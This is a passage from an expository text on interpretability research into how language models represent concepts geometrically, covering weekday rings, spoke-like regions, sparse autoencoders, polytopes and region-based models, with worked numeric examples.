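Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping autoencoder entries that point in similar directions. To exclude features that merely combine several simpler ones, they call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, and dog breeds could split into one feature per breed, because a dog has only one breed. A circle does not split in either way. If its first coordinate is 1, for instance,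 the second has to be 0, so the coordinates are not independent.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. They then moved a model's vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

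Defenders of linear features can accept most of this. Engels and colleagues say that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so they reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. A single direction may even distinguish weekdays as a group from other words. Engels and colleagues found an "intensity" direction, a third axis along which the circle's radius changes, so the whole structure resembles a cone. If weekdays have values near 1 on this axis and other words have values near 0, a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

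### One ring or seven places

A smooth curve through the vectors for the seven weekdays doesn't show whether the arcs between them have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that the words "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday's vector towards the previous or the next day, as expected if the ring represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this more closely in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. They averaged the vectors for each day, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, and moved vectors along it in layer 2 at a constant speed.

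The later layers responded in steps, with output that hardly changed near a weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. The researchers then measured how sensitive layer 28 was to small changes in layer 2, both on and off the curve. They found seven areas of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extend outwards from the centre like spokes.

The later layers respond in nearly the same way throughout each spoke, so the spokes come close to being regions that belong to the network. They are long, so a ball would fit them poorly. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday words, but a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words. The response was smoother when they instead moved the vectors in layer 28, which is close to the output.

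Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might fill the arcs between days on the ring. Times of day moved a weekday's vector around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the train time the model predicted by about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction off the ring that separates late from early changed the prediction by one to two hours. The day therefore behaves like a region and the time of day like a direction.

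The vectors' length also reflected uncertainty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved along one day's spoke towards the centre. When the two days were equally likely, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty, but no closer to the arc between the days. The direction account would predict this.

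The problem of the black cat also arises in ordinary text. In thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday, vectors for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average within the ring's plane, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Balls that include most of each day's vectors would therefore overlap. But when Gupta and colleagues swapped the final weekday for each of the other six, a given context shifted all seven vectors by about the same amount. After they subtracted this shared shift, the typical distance from a day's average fell to 0.23 radii, and the seven clusters separated. In this plane, a region picks out "Monday" well only after we subtract what the context adds, which means treating the vector as a sum. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, also form separate clusters.

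### Curves inside a sum

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose that a representation is a sum of points on curves or surfaces, and that an ordinary feature direction is the special case where the curve is a straight ray. In this account, the vector for a sentence about a black cat on a Monday could be the sum of a term along "cat", a term along "black" and a point on the weekday ring.

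A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a ring with a small group of entries that it uses for every point, or with many entries that are each active on one part of the ring. A small group needs at least three entries for a circle around the origin, because activations can't be negative and two entries reach only the wedge between them. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found an inefficient mixture of the two, which needed far more entries to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, some entries were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade. For weekdays, individual entries responded to individual days, so a method designed to find directions had divided the ring into regions.

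This could explain why single entries steer a model poorly. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), adding Tuesday's direction to Monday's vector gives (1.62, 0.78). That point is halfway between the two days in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Bhalla and colleagues similarly suggest that autoencoders can learn different entries in each training run because there are many ways to divide up the same ring.

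They also found that the model's output changed smoothly when they moved vectors in layer 19 between the averages of two weekdays. This does not show that earlier layers represent anything between Wednesday and Thursday, because Gupta and colleagues found steps in layer 2 and smoother changes in layer 28.

### Categories as polytopes

According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models represent categories as polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides, such as triangles or cubes. In their account, the vectors of a category's members are the corners of a polytope, usually a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their higher-dimensional counterpart). A concept without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", is a vector with a fixed length.

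For example, let the vectors for cat, dog and horse be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that the category "animal" is the triangle between them. The direction (1, 1, 1) represents "animal", and its dot product is 1 with every corner and therefore with every point in the triangle. The step from dog to cat is (1, −1, 0), whose dot product with (1, 1, 1) is 0. Moving within the triangle therefore changes which animal the vector represents without changing how strongly it represents "animal". *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes this general idea as encoding hierarchy through orthogonality.

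However, the shape alone is weak evidence, because in a layer with thousands of units it is as easy to find as a separating hyperplane. Thirty random words would normally also form the corners of a simplex, and some direction would have a dot product of exactly 1 with all of them. The proposal is informative when it predicts the dot product for an animal that researchers did not use to find the direction.

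Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. As with the activity of single units, we can double one coordinate of every word vector without changing the model's output, provided that we halve the same coordinate of the context vectors that multiply them. This turns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product" before they compare directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The region account has a similar problem, because this stretching turns a ball into an ellipsoid, although a half-space remains a half-space.

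### Polytopes on which the network is linear

Sid Black and colleagues use polytopes quite differently in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). They propose treating the pieces of a piecewise linear network, which are polytopes, as its basic parts, rather than units or directions. If the network's units output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of a unit's inputs plus a constant, each piece corresponds to one pattern of units that are on (s > 0) or off. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern form a convex polytope.

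Suppose the layer after our cat vectors has two units, with outputs max(0, x − y) and max(0, x + y − 4). For the plain cat (3, 0), the first unit is on and the second is off. For the black cat (3, 2), both are on, so the two cats lie in different polytopes. Moving from (3, 0) along the cat direction also turns the second unit on once we pass (4, 0). Adding the same amount of "cat" therefore has a different effect before and after that point. This is a good argument against treating directions as basic, because a direction has a constant effect only within a polytope.

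Black and colleagues predict that a direction with several unrelated meanings will pass through several regions that each have one meaning. They also expect polytope boundaries to reflect boundaries in meaning, and polytopes to determine where a feature direction is valid. As Engels and colleagues describe the proposal, a linear representation could be valid where polytope boundaries are sparse.

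A single polytope is too small to be a concept. Polytopes, like the cells of discrete sequence chunking, can be so numerous that every photograph of a cat falls in a different one. Black and colleagues compare polytopes to atoms and groups of them to molecules, but a researcher still has to decide which polytopes together make up "cat". LLaMA-3 has no exact polytopes, because its units use smooth functions. The sensitivity measurements of Gupta and colleagues may be more practical for LLaMA-3, since they also show where the network's response changes quickly.

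### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine the two accounts. They model a layer's vectors as a collection of up to 32,000 regions, and each region k has a centre μ_k and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W_k. A vector in the region is approximately

h ≈ μ_k + W_k z,

where z lists how far the vector extends along each local direction. The regions are Gaussian, so membership falls off smoothly from the centre, and faster in some directions than in others.

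Measuring distance relative to a region's spread in each direction solves the problem of the black cat. Suppose plain and black cats form one region around (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the cat direction and 2 along the black direction. The black cat at (3, 2) is one standard deviation from the centre, and the faint cat at (1, 0) is four away.

Shafran and colleagues fitted such models to 100 million vectors each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They then used a benchmark that tests whether changing part of a vector changes one particular property in the language model's answers, such as the continent of a city. On Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 85.7 percent for continents, compared with 71.7 percent for sparse autoencoders. The centres alone scored about the same as the full model, so the choice of region was enough for continents. But when the language model had to keep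 track of the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the score fell from 80 to 39 percent without the local directions.

Continents are mutually exclusive, so this result fits the view that regions suit exclusive categories. But the best method overall was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a linear subspace for a given property. It scored 92 percent on the multiple-choice task and did nearly as well as the regions on continents. Linear structure clearly carries much of the information these models use, even where autoencoders fail to find that structure without labels.

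Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96 percent of their reconstructions by length, against 29 percent for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is uneven because their method has only two parts to judge for each vector, the centre and the local offset, while an autoencoder has many. Also, people judged whether a local offset placed the vector among similar examples, while a language model checked the autoencoder's entries against existing descriptions. In steering experiments on Gemma-2-2B, moving vectors towards a centre achieved roughly twice the median score of using autoencoder entries, though prompting the model worked better than either.

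Even these more flexible regions do not correspond to concepts one to one. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. For 61 percent of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20 percent all three did. In one case, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together covered the theme of emotions. A researcher who wants a single region for "emotion" has to choose which of these to combine.
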